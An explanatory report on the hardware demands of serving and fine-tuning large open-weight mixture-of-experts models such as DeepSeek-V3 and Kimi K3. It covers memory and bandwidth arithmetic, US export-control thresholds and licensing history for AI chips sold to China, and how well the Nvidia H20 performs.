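# Running and Fine-Tuning Frontier-Class Open Models on Older, Gaming, Export-Compliant and Chinese Chips

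## What do serving and fine-tuning an open model demand of a chip?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numerical parameters set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish many of the largest ones, and the French company Mistral and Amazon added models of similar size in late 2026. "Open" refers only to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This hardly matters to anyone using a model after its release, because the weights are enough to run and alter it.

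Running a model to answer requests (serving, or inference) takes an accelerator, a chip built or used for the matrix arithmetic of AI, most often a GPU. Fine-tuning, or training a released model further to change its behaviour or skills, also takes an accelerator, and it needs memory for more than the weights. The United States restricts the export of the best accelerators, above all to China. People without access to them can use gaming graphics cards, chips whose performance Nvidia reduced to satisfy the export rules, Chinese-made accelerators, or older cards of the A100 generation. Whether any of these is adequate depends on how much memory the chip has and how fast it reads that memory, calculates, and exchanges data with other chips.

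Today's largest open models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which changes the balance between these four. In an older "dense" model, every token (a word or a piece of one) passes through all the parameters. An MoE model splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The worked example here is DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1, which have 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model and its hardware, describes 256 routed experts. Each token goes to eight of them and to one more that all tokens share. Roughly, the total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count determines how fast it runs.

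### Memory

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache

DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, or one byte, so the weights take about 671 GB. They take 1,342 GB in the older 16-bit format, BF16, and about 336 GB in 4 bits. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it reduces accuracy somewhat. In trials on smaller DeepSeek models, Zhao and colleagues found a relative accuracy loss below 0.25 percent when they trained in 8 bits instead of 16. Converting a finished model to 4 bits is riskier, and some developers now prepare for it during training. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for use with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards.

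The rule predicts real installations well. SGLang's *DeepSeek V3/V3.1/R1 使用指南*, a usage guide for an open-source serving engine, recommends sixteen H100s for the 8-bit model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 640 GB, just short of the 671 GB needed. The guide recommends 32 A100s for the 16-bit version (sixteen 80 GB cards would hold 1,280 GB, again just short) and eight for a 4-bit version. The rule also comes close on file sizes. It predicts that Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo will take 550 GB, 1.1 TB and 2.2 TB in 4, 8 and 16 bits; eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives 626 GB, 1.17 TB and 2.22 TB. The 4-bit file is 14 percent larger than predicted, partly because its format, MXFP4, adds a shared scaling factor to every 32 numbers. Developers also tend to leave some layers in higher precision.

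The server also needs memory for the KV cache. To write the next token, a model needs intermediate results (the "keys" and "values") for every earlier token of the conversation, and the server stores them to avoid computing them again. V3 compresses them to about 70 KB per token, while Meta's dense Llama-3.1 405B needs 516 KB, according to the same paper. A 10,000-token conversation therefore takes only 0.7 GB with V3, but a thousand such conversations at once take 703 GB, more than the model's weights.

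The cache needed per token has been shrinking fast. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* puts it at 890 bytes for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, which is about an eightieth of V3's. Kimi K3 needs about 27 KB per token, plus a fixed block for each request.

### Speed for a single user

A server answers a request in two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens side by side. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token requires a fresh pass through the active parameters. With only one user (a batch of one) the chip fetches every active parameter from memory, uses it for a couple of operations and moves on. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second, then sets the limit:

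decode ceiling = memory bandwidth ÷ active bytes

V3's active bytes come to 37 GB in 8 bits, so each terabyte per second of bandwidth allows at most 27 tokens a second, or 54 in 4 bits. Nvidia's H20, the best-known of the chips cut down for China, reads 4.0 TB a second, which limits it to 108 tokens a second in 8 bits and 216 in 4 bits. The model doesn't fit on a single H20. If several chips each keep some of the layers and work in turn, the ceiling is the same as for one chip. If they split every layer, their bandwidths add up, but they must exchange results at each layer.

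The rule gives an upper limit, and fast chips working in groups fall well short of it. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, by LMSYS, the research group behind SGLang, reports about 113 tokens a second for a single user on Nvidia's GB300, a much newer chip that reads 8 TB a second. K3's 104 billion active parameters would nominally take up 52 GB in 4 bits, but LMSYS puts the attention weights alone at 72 GB, a size consistent with 16-bit storage. The active bytes are therefore nearer 106 GB, and eight GB300s (the group LMSYS used in other tests of K3) should in theory reach 600 tokens a second. Most of the shortfall arises because each token requires hundreds of small computing steps, each with a start-up delay, and the chips wait for one another at every layer.

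One way past this limit is to have a small draft model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check all the guesses in a single pass through its weights. LMSYS used this method to raise K3's speed from 113 to about 423 tokens a second. V3 has a simpler version built in. Zhao and colleagues report that it guesses the second token ahead correctly 80 to 90 percent of the time and makes text generation 1.8 times as fast.

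Prefill strains a different part of the chip. Since thousands of prompt tokens go through together, each parameter that the chip fetches serves many of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck:

prefill operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens + attention

The factor 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. V3 needs 74 billion operations per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 740 trillion operations, not counting attention, the step in which each token draws on all earlier ones. A chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would need about two and a half seconds.

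Attention adds little computation on short prompts but a lot on long ones. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation for V3 at 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. A training step takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass, so the forward pass takes about 83 billion per token, some 9 billion more than the rule gives for the parameters. Attention accounts for the difference, and its operations per token grow in proportion to the length of the text. On a text ten times as long, they would exceed the operations for the parameters. A chip with fast memory and weak arithmetic can therefore generate text quickly but still take a long time to process a long document.

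### Many users, many chips

At a batch of one, an H20 running 8-bit weights performs at most about 8 trillion operations a second, a few percent of its capacity. Batching uses more of that capacity because the chip reads each block of weights once and applies it to the tokens of many users.

An MoE model makes this harder, because different users' tokens use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) shows that as the batch grows, the number of weights the chips must read climbs from 37 billion towards the full 671 billion. If the router picked experts evenly, a batch of 32 tokens would already use about 64 percent of them. The chips would read some 430 GB, or 14 GB per token, against 37 GB for a lone user, so batching 32 users would cut the reading per token by less than a factor of three. With 1,024 tokens in the batch, the chips would read only about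 0.7 GB per token, and each expert would process 32 tokens. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), which approaches the question from the hardware side, likewise concludes that large batches bring the experts' work near the point where arithmetic and memory speed are in balance. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per token, because each user has a separate cache that the chips must read for every token.

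Batches of that size need a lot of memory, so operators spread the experts over many chips (expert parallelism). Each token must then travel to its experts and back at every layer, so the speed of the links between chips matters. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes if each chip holds one expert, handles 32 tokens at a time and has a 400-gigabit (50 GB/s) network link. Sending the tokens out and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds. Two half-batches alternate so that one can compute while the other communicates, which makes 242 microseconds a layer. Across V3's 61 layers, a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips calculate. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 connected GPUs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens a second. The paper presents this second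 figure as theoretical and untested.

DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links. It connects to the other GPUs in its server at 400 GB/s instead of 900. DeepSeek designed its model to work within this limit. It sorted the experts into eight groups, one per server, and sent each token to at most four servers, which reduces traffic on the slow network between them. A chip with weak links can thus still run a model if the model's designers do extra work to accommodate it.

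### The models that chips now have to hold

V3 is small by the standards of late 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights in 4 bits, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | – | 800 GB |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | – | about 500 GB |
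| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 276 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 (for comparison) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB |

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists MXFP4 as the released format, so K3's users start at 4 bits and cannot easily halve the size of the weights again. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports the same two parameter counts for the successor, whose weights Moonshot published in early November 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December; its active count comes from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). The source for Mistral's model is Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), and the source for V4 Pro is Shan, Quilici and Chen's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026). Z.ai's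 GLM-5 series and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro compete with these models.

A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. In 4 bits, a terabyte per second of memory bandwidth allows at most 19 tokens a second from K3 and 125 from V4.1-Flash. Larger models aren't always better, either. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash beats V4 Pro on its benchmarks at about a third of the size, and since mid-September DeepSeek has sent requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash.

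All this matters more because open models are not far behind the closed ones that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of capabilities was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

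Developers' own tests are more favorable to open models. In Moonshot's, K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Metro Libre. But Tom's Hardware reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave 58 to Opus 5.5 and 45 to an October revision of V4.1-Flash, which the firm ranks second among large open models. It is safer to assume that open models lag by some months.

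### What a mass service took in early 2025

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it served V3 and R1 to the public in early 2025. It ran them on H800s in eight-chip servers (nodes), with separate nodes for prefill and decode. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that each prefill unit used 4 nodes, or 32 chips, and each decode unit used 18 nodes, or 144 chips. Over 24 hours, the service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Because users often resend the same conversation or document, 56.3 percent of the input was already cached on disk and did not need to be processed again.

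According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each eight-chip node processes 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill (including cache hits) or generates 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. That is about 9,200 or 1,850 tokens a second per chip. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that the fleet averaged 226.75 nodes (roughly 1,800 chips) and peaked at 278 (roughly 2,200 chips).

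These numbers are consistent. At the stated speeds, the day's input would occupy about 95 nodes around the clock and the day's output about 131, for a total of 226 or 227. Averaged over the whole fleet, including the prefill machines, output is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, which is the better figure for estimating how many chips a service needs.

Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. A decoding chip producing 1,850 tokens a second must therefore have been working on nearly 90 answers at once, and the fleet on more than 90,000. An H800 reads about 3.35 TB a second from memory, so even in theory it could not have produced more than 90 tokens a second for a single user. Batching accounts for the twentyfold difference between that limit and the 1,850 tokens a second each chip produced.

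The figures in DeepSeek's report are the company's own, but outsiders have come close to matching them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a copy of the system on 96 H100s that handled 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per node. The test conditions were easier than those of DeepSeek's live service, because the H100s had full-bandwidth links and every prompt was 2,000 tokens long.

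The figures are dated because DeepSeek has moved to other models and software has improved. The vLLM project later reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 with its serving engine. The H200 is the H100's successor, with more and faster memory. Software can also distort a comparison between chips, particularly in the first weeks after a model appears. Shan and colleagues, for example, claim a hundredfold improvement for DeepSeek V4 within 26 days.

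A single throughput number also leaves out how fast each user gets an answer, which an operator can improve by accepting lower total throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports a peak of 2,965 tokens a second for the chip, counting tokens both read and written, but only 982 when every user must get 50 a second. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, also from SemiAnalysis, reports a peak of 1,376 and just 74 at the same speed per user. The H200's lead therefore grows from about twofold to thirteenfold when users need fast answers. Memory is probably part of the reason, since eight H200s can hold the 8-bit model in one server, whereas H100s need two servers and the slower network between them. A modest difference in memory can therefore determine whether a chip suits a given service.

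### Three standards of "enough"

The loosest standard is serving one user, either a person or an automated agent, in a single conversation at ten tokens a second or more, somewhat faster than most people read. The machine must hold the whole model, but part of it can sit in ordinary computer memory. At ten tokens a second, V3 needs an effective bandwidth of 0.37 TB a second at 8 bits and half that at 4 bits. Zhao and colleagues cite a roughly $10,000 server with a single consumer GPU that runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. Links between chips hardly matter at this level, and the user can tolerate a long wait for prefill.

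An organisation has to serve dozens to a few hundred simultaneous users or agents, often with long documents or code, at a speed that people will accept for daily work. The weights and everyone's KV cache have to fit in accelerator memory, and prefill has to keep up with incoming requests. One server or a handful is usually enough, although large models and long sessions fill the memory of even the best servers. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions with K3 on eight GB300s, throughput collapsed at 16 sessions because each chip kept its own full copy of the cache. After LMSYS divided the cache among the chips, the same eight handled 48 sessions and generated 541 tokens a second in total, about 11 per session.

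A mass service generates tens of thousands of answers at once, day and night, at a cost per token that customers or investors will pay. It needs large batches, good links between servers, dependable software, thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. A weaker chip can still be used, but if it generates half as many tokens a second as DeepSeek's H800s did, the operator has to find, house and power about 3,600 chips to do the work of 1,800 H800s.

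## Which chips do export rules restrict, and which do they leave within reach?

US export rules classify AI chips mainly by how fast they calculate. The published thresholds don't cover memory size or bandwidth (how quickly a chip reads its memory), even though bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip generates an answer for a single user. Nvidia's H20, for example, has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but about a fifth more memory bandwidth.

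The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. A buyer in Germany or Japan can generally order any Nvidia chip, but an exporter needs a licence from BIS to send the more powerful ones to China or to a number of other countries. Moving abroad doesn't free a Chinese company from the rules. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the requirement also applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in other countries. ("D:5" is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.)

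### Total processing performance

Restricted AI chips appear on the US control list under the number 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry, which starts from a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second. Data sheets count each of these as two operations, so anyone can find a chip's TPP by multiplying its advertised speed by the number of bits. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

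989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same (1,979 × 8). If a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest value.

BIS calculates TPP using only a chip's speed on dense matrices, but Nvidia often quotes speeds for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. These sparse figures are double the dense ones, and using them would give the H100 an incorrect TPP of 31,664. The dense figures give a TPP of 4,992 for the A100 (312 × 16) and 2,368 for the H20 (148 × 16).

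The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. This measure keeps a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The H20's die is the same size, but much of its arithmetic capacity is switched off, so its density is only 2.9.

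A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these limits. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is slightly below 3.2. The A100, which Nvidia designed in 2020, before any of these limits existed, is 4 percent above the 4,800 limit.

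### Gaming cards

The rules are looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, whatever their density. Those at 4,800 or more fall under 3A090, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception that requires notifying BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence. BIS doesn't offer that exception for data-centre chips in the same class.

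The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, has a TPP of 5,285 and is therefore restricted. For China, Nvidia made the 4090D, which has about 11% fewer cores and a TPP of 4,707. It did the same in the next generation, where the RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 and the Chinese 5090D has a TPP of 4,750. Both Chinese cards launched with the same memory as the originals, so in principle they generate text for a single user just as fast.

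The 4090D's die covers about 609 square millimetres and the 5090D's about 750, which gives densities of roughly 7.7 and 6.3. Both are above the 5.92 threshold, so Nvidia would need a licence if it sold the same silicon as a data-centre product. The exemption for gaming cards depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, not on where the buyer installs it.

Export rules restrict even some old chips and consumer chips, including the A100, which is three generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and the 4090, which is a video game card.

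### How the line moved, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. They applied only to chips that exceeded both an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and a speed of 600 GB a second for links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links to 400 GB a second. This produced the A800, a modified A100, and the H800, which DeepSeek used. Both kept the arithmetic speed and memory of the originals.

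A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced the link test with the current paragraphs .a and .b. BIS explained in 2025 that it had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those the rule covered. From November 2023, exporting the A800, H800 or RTX 4090 to China required authorisation. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

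The H20 stayed below those limits, but the US government still restricted it. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and assured Nvidia three months later that sales could resume. The thresholds in 3A090 didn't change during this time. The government had halted exports by informing Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This was the first sign of the US government restricting finished AI chips based on their memory bandwidth.

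A chip can go from unrestricted to forbidden to eligible for an export license within months, even if neither the chip nor the published thresholds change. Any statement that a chip is legal to export needs to specify the date and destination.

### January 2026: the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and reads that memory at 4.8 TB a second. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. Until the end of 2025, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

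BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case whether to license exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, if they were already on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6 TB a second. Nvidia's GB300 is well over the bandwidth limit, at 8 TB a second. Chips slower than the H200 also qualify, so in principle an exporter can apply to send H100s or A100s.

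Exporters still need a licence for these chips and must meet several conditions. Exports of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep military users from accessing the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. The chips therefore enter the country on their way to China, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they incur a 25 percent tariff on entry.

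Under one licence condition, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to end users whom the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from training or fine-tuning a model on licensed H200s and then publishing the weights. BIS doesn't discuss that case in the rule.

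The change applies only to direct exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere, and appears to have applied it strictly. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, though this is a news aggregator's summary and so weaker evidence than the rules themselves.

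### Beijing's limits

Chips that the US has licensed for export still need Beijing's permission to enter China. As of July 2026, Washington was licensing more buyers of Nvidia's H200, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China has used its import permits to push its technology companies towards buying domestic chips. The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company must keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

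Both governments' rules are hard to satisfy at once, because the United States wants the chips in China while Beijing wants most of them elsewhere. Hong Kong satisfies both, since BIS treats it as part of China and Beijing treats it as separate from the mainland for imports. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were being held there awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and this difference in treatment may be why.

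Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, at least for now. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts this on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Hopper generation includes the H20, H100 and H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed products to China in the previous quarter, and Kress gave no reason for stopping.

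### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips while demand for them in China collapsed. BIS had seemed to accept these overseas rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

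BIS closed much of this route with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that data centres in third countries must not become a way around the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send 3A090 chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That equals about 758 H100s or H200s, or 2,400 A100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites which share their workloads over a network count as one data centre, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the chips between connected buildings.

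Earlier rules mostly applied when a chip changed hands or crossed a border, but this one also applies to chips already in place. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia needs BIS's permission to start renting its existing H100s to Chinese companies above the limit (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts computing power used exclusively for systems that recommend products or content, but not computing power used to serve a language model. The limit is the same whether the customer is training a model or only running one.

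The wording "to or for" a Chinese company extends the rule further. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS applies it even when the data centre's customer is not Chinese, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean firm that rents a few thousand H100s to run Kimi K3 and sells the answers to companies in Shanghai could fall under it. An American firm that uses the same chips to run the same Chinese model for American customers would not, because the rule depends on who receives the computing power, not who made the model.

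BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for users that have a US headquarters or parent company. Holland & Knight's account of 1 December also lists the United Arab Emirates, where deals between pre-approved parties are exempt. At the same time, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for the strongest chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rescission also removed the rule's classification for the weights of advanced closed models. That classification had never covered published weights.

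It is unclear how well the new rule will hold up. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, but National Law Review mocks that claim because companies had reason to believe the opposite for three years. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier pressed Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted its authority to act without one. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule. Congress is also considering tighter limits, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would let it block exports of AI chips to China.

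### Where each chip stands

The Nvidia figures below are peak values based on the company's specifications. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C are outside estimates, and Huawei announced those for its successor, the 950PR, in September 2025. Speeds are in trillions of dense 16-bit operations a second unless marked otherwise. The gaming cards reach the listed speeds only when they also add up results in 16 bits. They run at half that speed with the more precise 32-bit sums common in training.

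| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Speed | TPP | Status for China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.0 | 330 | 5,285 | Restricted since November 2023; licence or notified exception |
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 1.0 | 294 | 4,707 | Below the limit for gaming cards |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 | 419 | 6,704 | Restricted since launch; licence or notified exception |
| RTX 5090D | 32 GB | 1.8 | 297 | 4,750 | Below the limit for gaming cards; Nvidia replaced it in 2025 with a 24 GB version |
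| A100 (80 GB) | 80 GB | 2.0 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 148 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Licence needed since 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
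| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 | about 780 | about 12,500 | Made for the Chinese market; BIS claims authority over it |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | As for the 910C |

Some chips are available to users in China because they fall below the export thresholds. At present these are mostly gaming cards such as the 4090D. They have little memory, so a large model needs many of them or must be kept partly in the computer's main memory. This kind of access is also the easiest for the US government to remove, as the H20's history shows.

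Licensed chips are much better, but a buyer needs a company willing to sell and permission from two governments. With Nvidia out of the market, few if any new H20s or H200s will arrive under license. AMD can still apply to export the MI325X.

The largest stock of good American chips in China is probably those that arrived before the relevant rule took effect: A100s from before October 2022; A800s, H800s and RTX 4090s from before November 2023; and H20s from before April 2025. US rules don't require their owners to return them or switch them off. BIS rules also cover resale within China, but the agency has little means of policing a second-hand market there. Some chips also arrived illegally. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had "not entirely prevented" their diversion to China.

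Finally, chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves are in practice outside US jurisdiction within China, but BIS claims that its rules can still apply to them. US rules extend to foreign-made chips if their production relied on American technology, software or tools, as nearly all advanced chip production does. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS argued that Chinese chips above the 3A090 thresholds had probably been made in breach of US rules, so anyone who bought, moved or used them without authorisation risked penalties. The first announcement referred to use "anywhere in the world", but the Commerce Department soon removed that phrase.

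The guidance has more effect outside China, in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, where a data-centre operator that installs Ascend chips may put its American suppliers, customers and banks at risk. BIS can't stop Huawei from delivering an Ascend server to a customer in Shenzhen, so within China it has to try to limit chip production instead. Since December 2024 it has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators depend on. Since January 2025 it has also required foreign chip factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule left Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

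## How well does the Nvidia H20 serve large open models?

Nvidia's H20 is good at generating text but slow at processing prompts. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. The H20 can be 20 percent faster than the H100 when running a small model for a few users, though some policy analysts have claimed that advantage for running models in general. When serving a large model to many users at once, an H20 generates about a third as many tokens as an H800, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory. Nvidia no longer ships the H20 to China, but the cards already there remain in use.

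### Operations per byte

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip depends on how many operations a task needs for each byte that the chip reads. Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its bandwidth gives the point at which the two are in balance, which engineers call the ridge point. In 8-bit arithmetic:

H20: 296 trillion operations ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes = 74 operations per byte

H100: 1,979 trillion operations ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes = about 590 operations per byte

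The H20 is faster than the H100 on tasks that need fewer than about 88 operations per byte read from memory. Below 74, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 has more of it. Above 590, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

Decode for a single user needs about two operations per byte of 8-bit weights. When *B* tokens from several users share the weights, this rises to 2*B*. In a mixture-of-experts model, *B* counts only the tokens that go to the same expert, according to *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026). An H20 therefore reaches its ridge point, where compute replaces memory bandwidth as the limit, when each expert handles 37 tokens at once, and an H100 at about 295. With 4-bit weights, the H20 reaches it at only 18 or 19 tokens, because the weights take up half as many bytes but need the same amount of arithmetic. Chips of this generation can store weights in 4 bits but must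 calculate in at least 8, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

In prefill, thousands of tokens share the weights, so both chips are far above their ridge points. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates the minimum prefill time for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which is the same size as V3. At half their peak speed, sixteen H20s need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,192-token prompt, and sixteen H100s need about 38.

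The H20's limited compute slows DeepSeek-V3's attention during decoding. The model's compressed KV cache saves memory but takes a lot of arithmetic to use. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese developer StepFun, counts 147 billion attention operations and 288 MB of cache reads for each token V3 generates at a context of about 8,000 tokens. That is 510 operations per byte, seven times the H20's ridge point. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B needs only 32 operations per byte, because its cache is larger and its attention simpler. StepFun estimated decoding costs on four kinds of chip and found the H20 cheapest for Qwen3-235B and the H800 cheapest for V3.

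StepFun's figures suggest that at long contexts, arithmetic limits the H20 more than memory does when it runs DeepSeek's V3. Somala argued the opposite in *Ban the H20* (2025), writing that very long contexts leave even DeepSeek's models limited by how fast the chip reads memory, which would favor chips with weak arithmetic. At 32,000 tokens of context, V3 needs about 660 billion operations for each new token, which limits an H20 to about 450 tokens a second across all its users, compared with about 3,000 for an H800. V3.2 reduces the problem because each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, which halves the total arithmetic in Liu's calculation for 8,192 tokens.

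### One server instead of two

A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold the 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1. The same model needs two H100 servers. For a small operator, this matters more than any difference in bandwidth.

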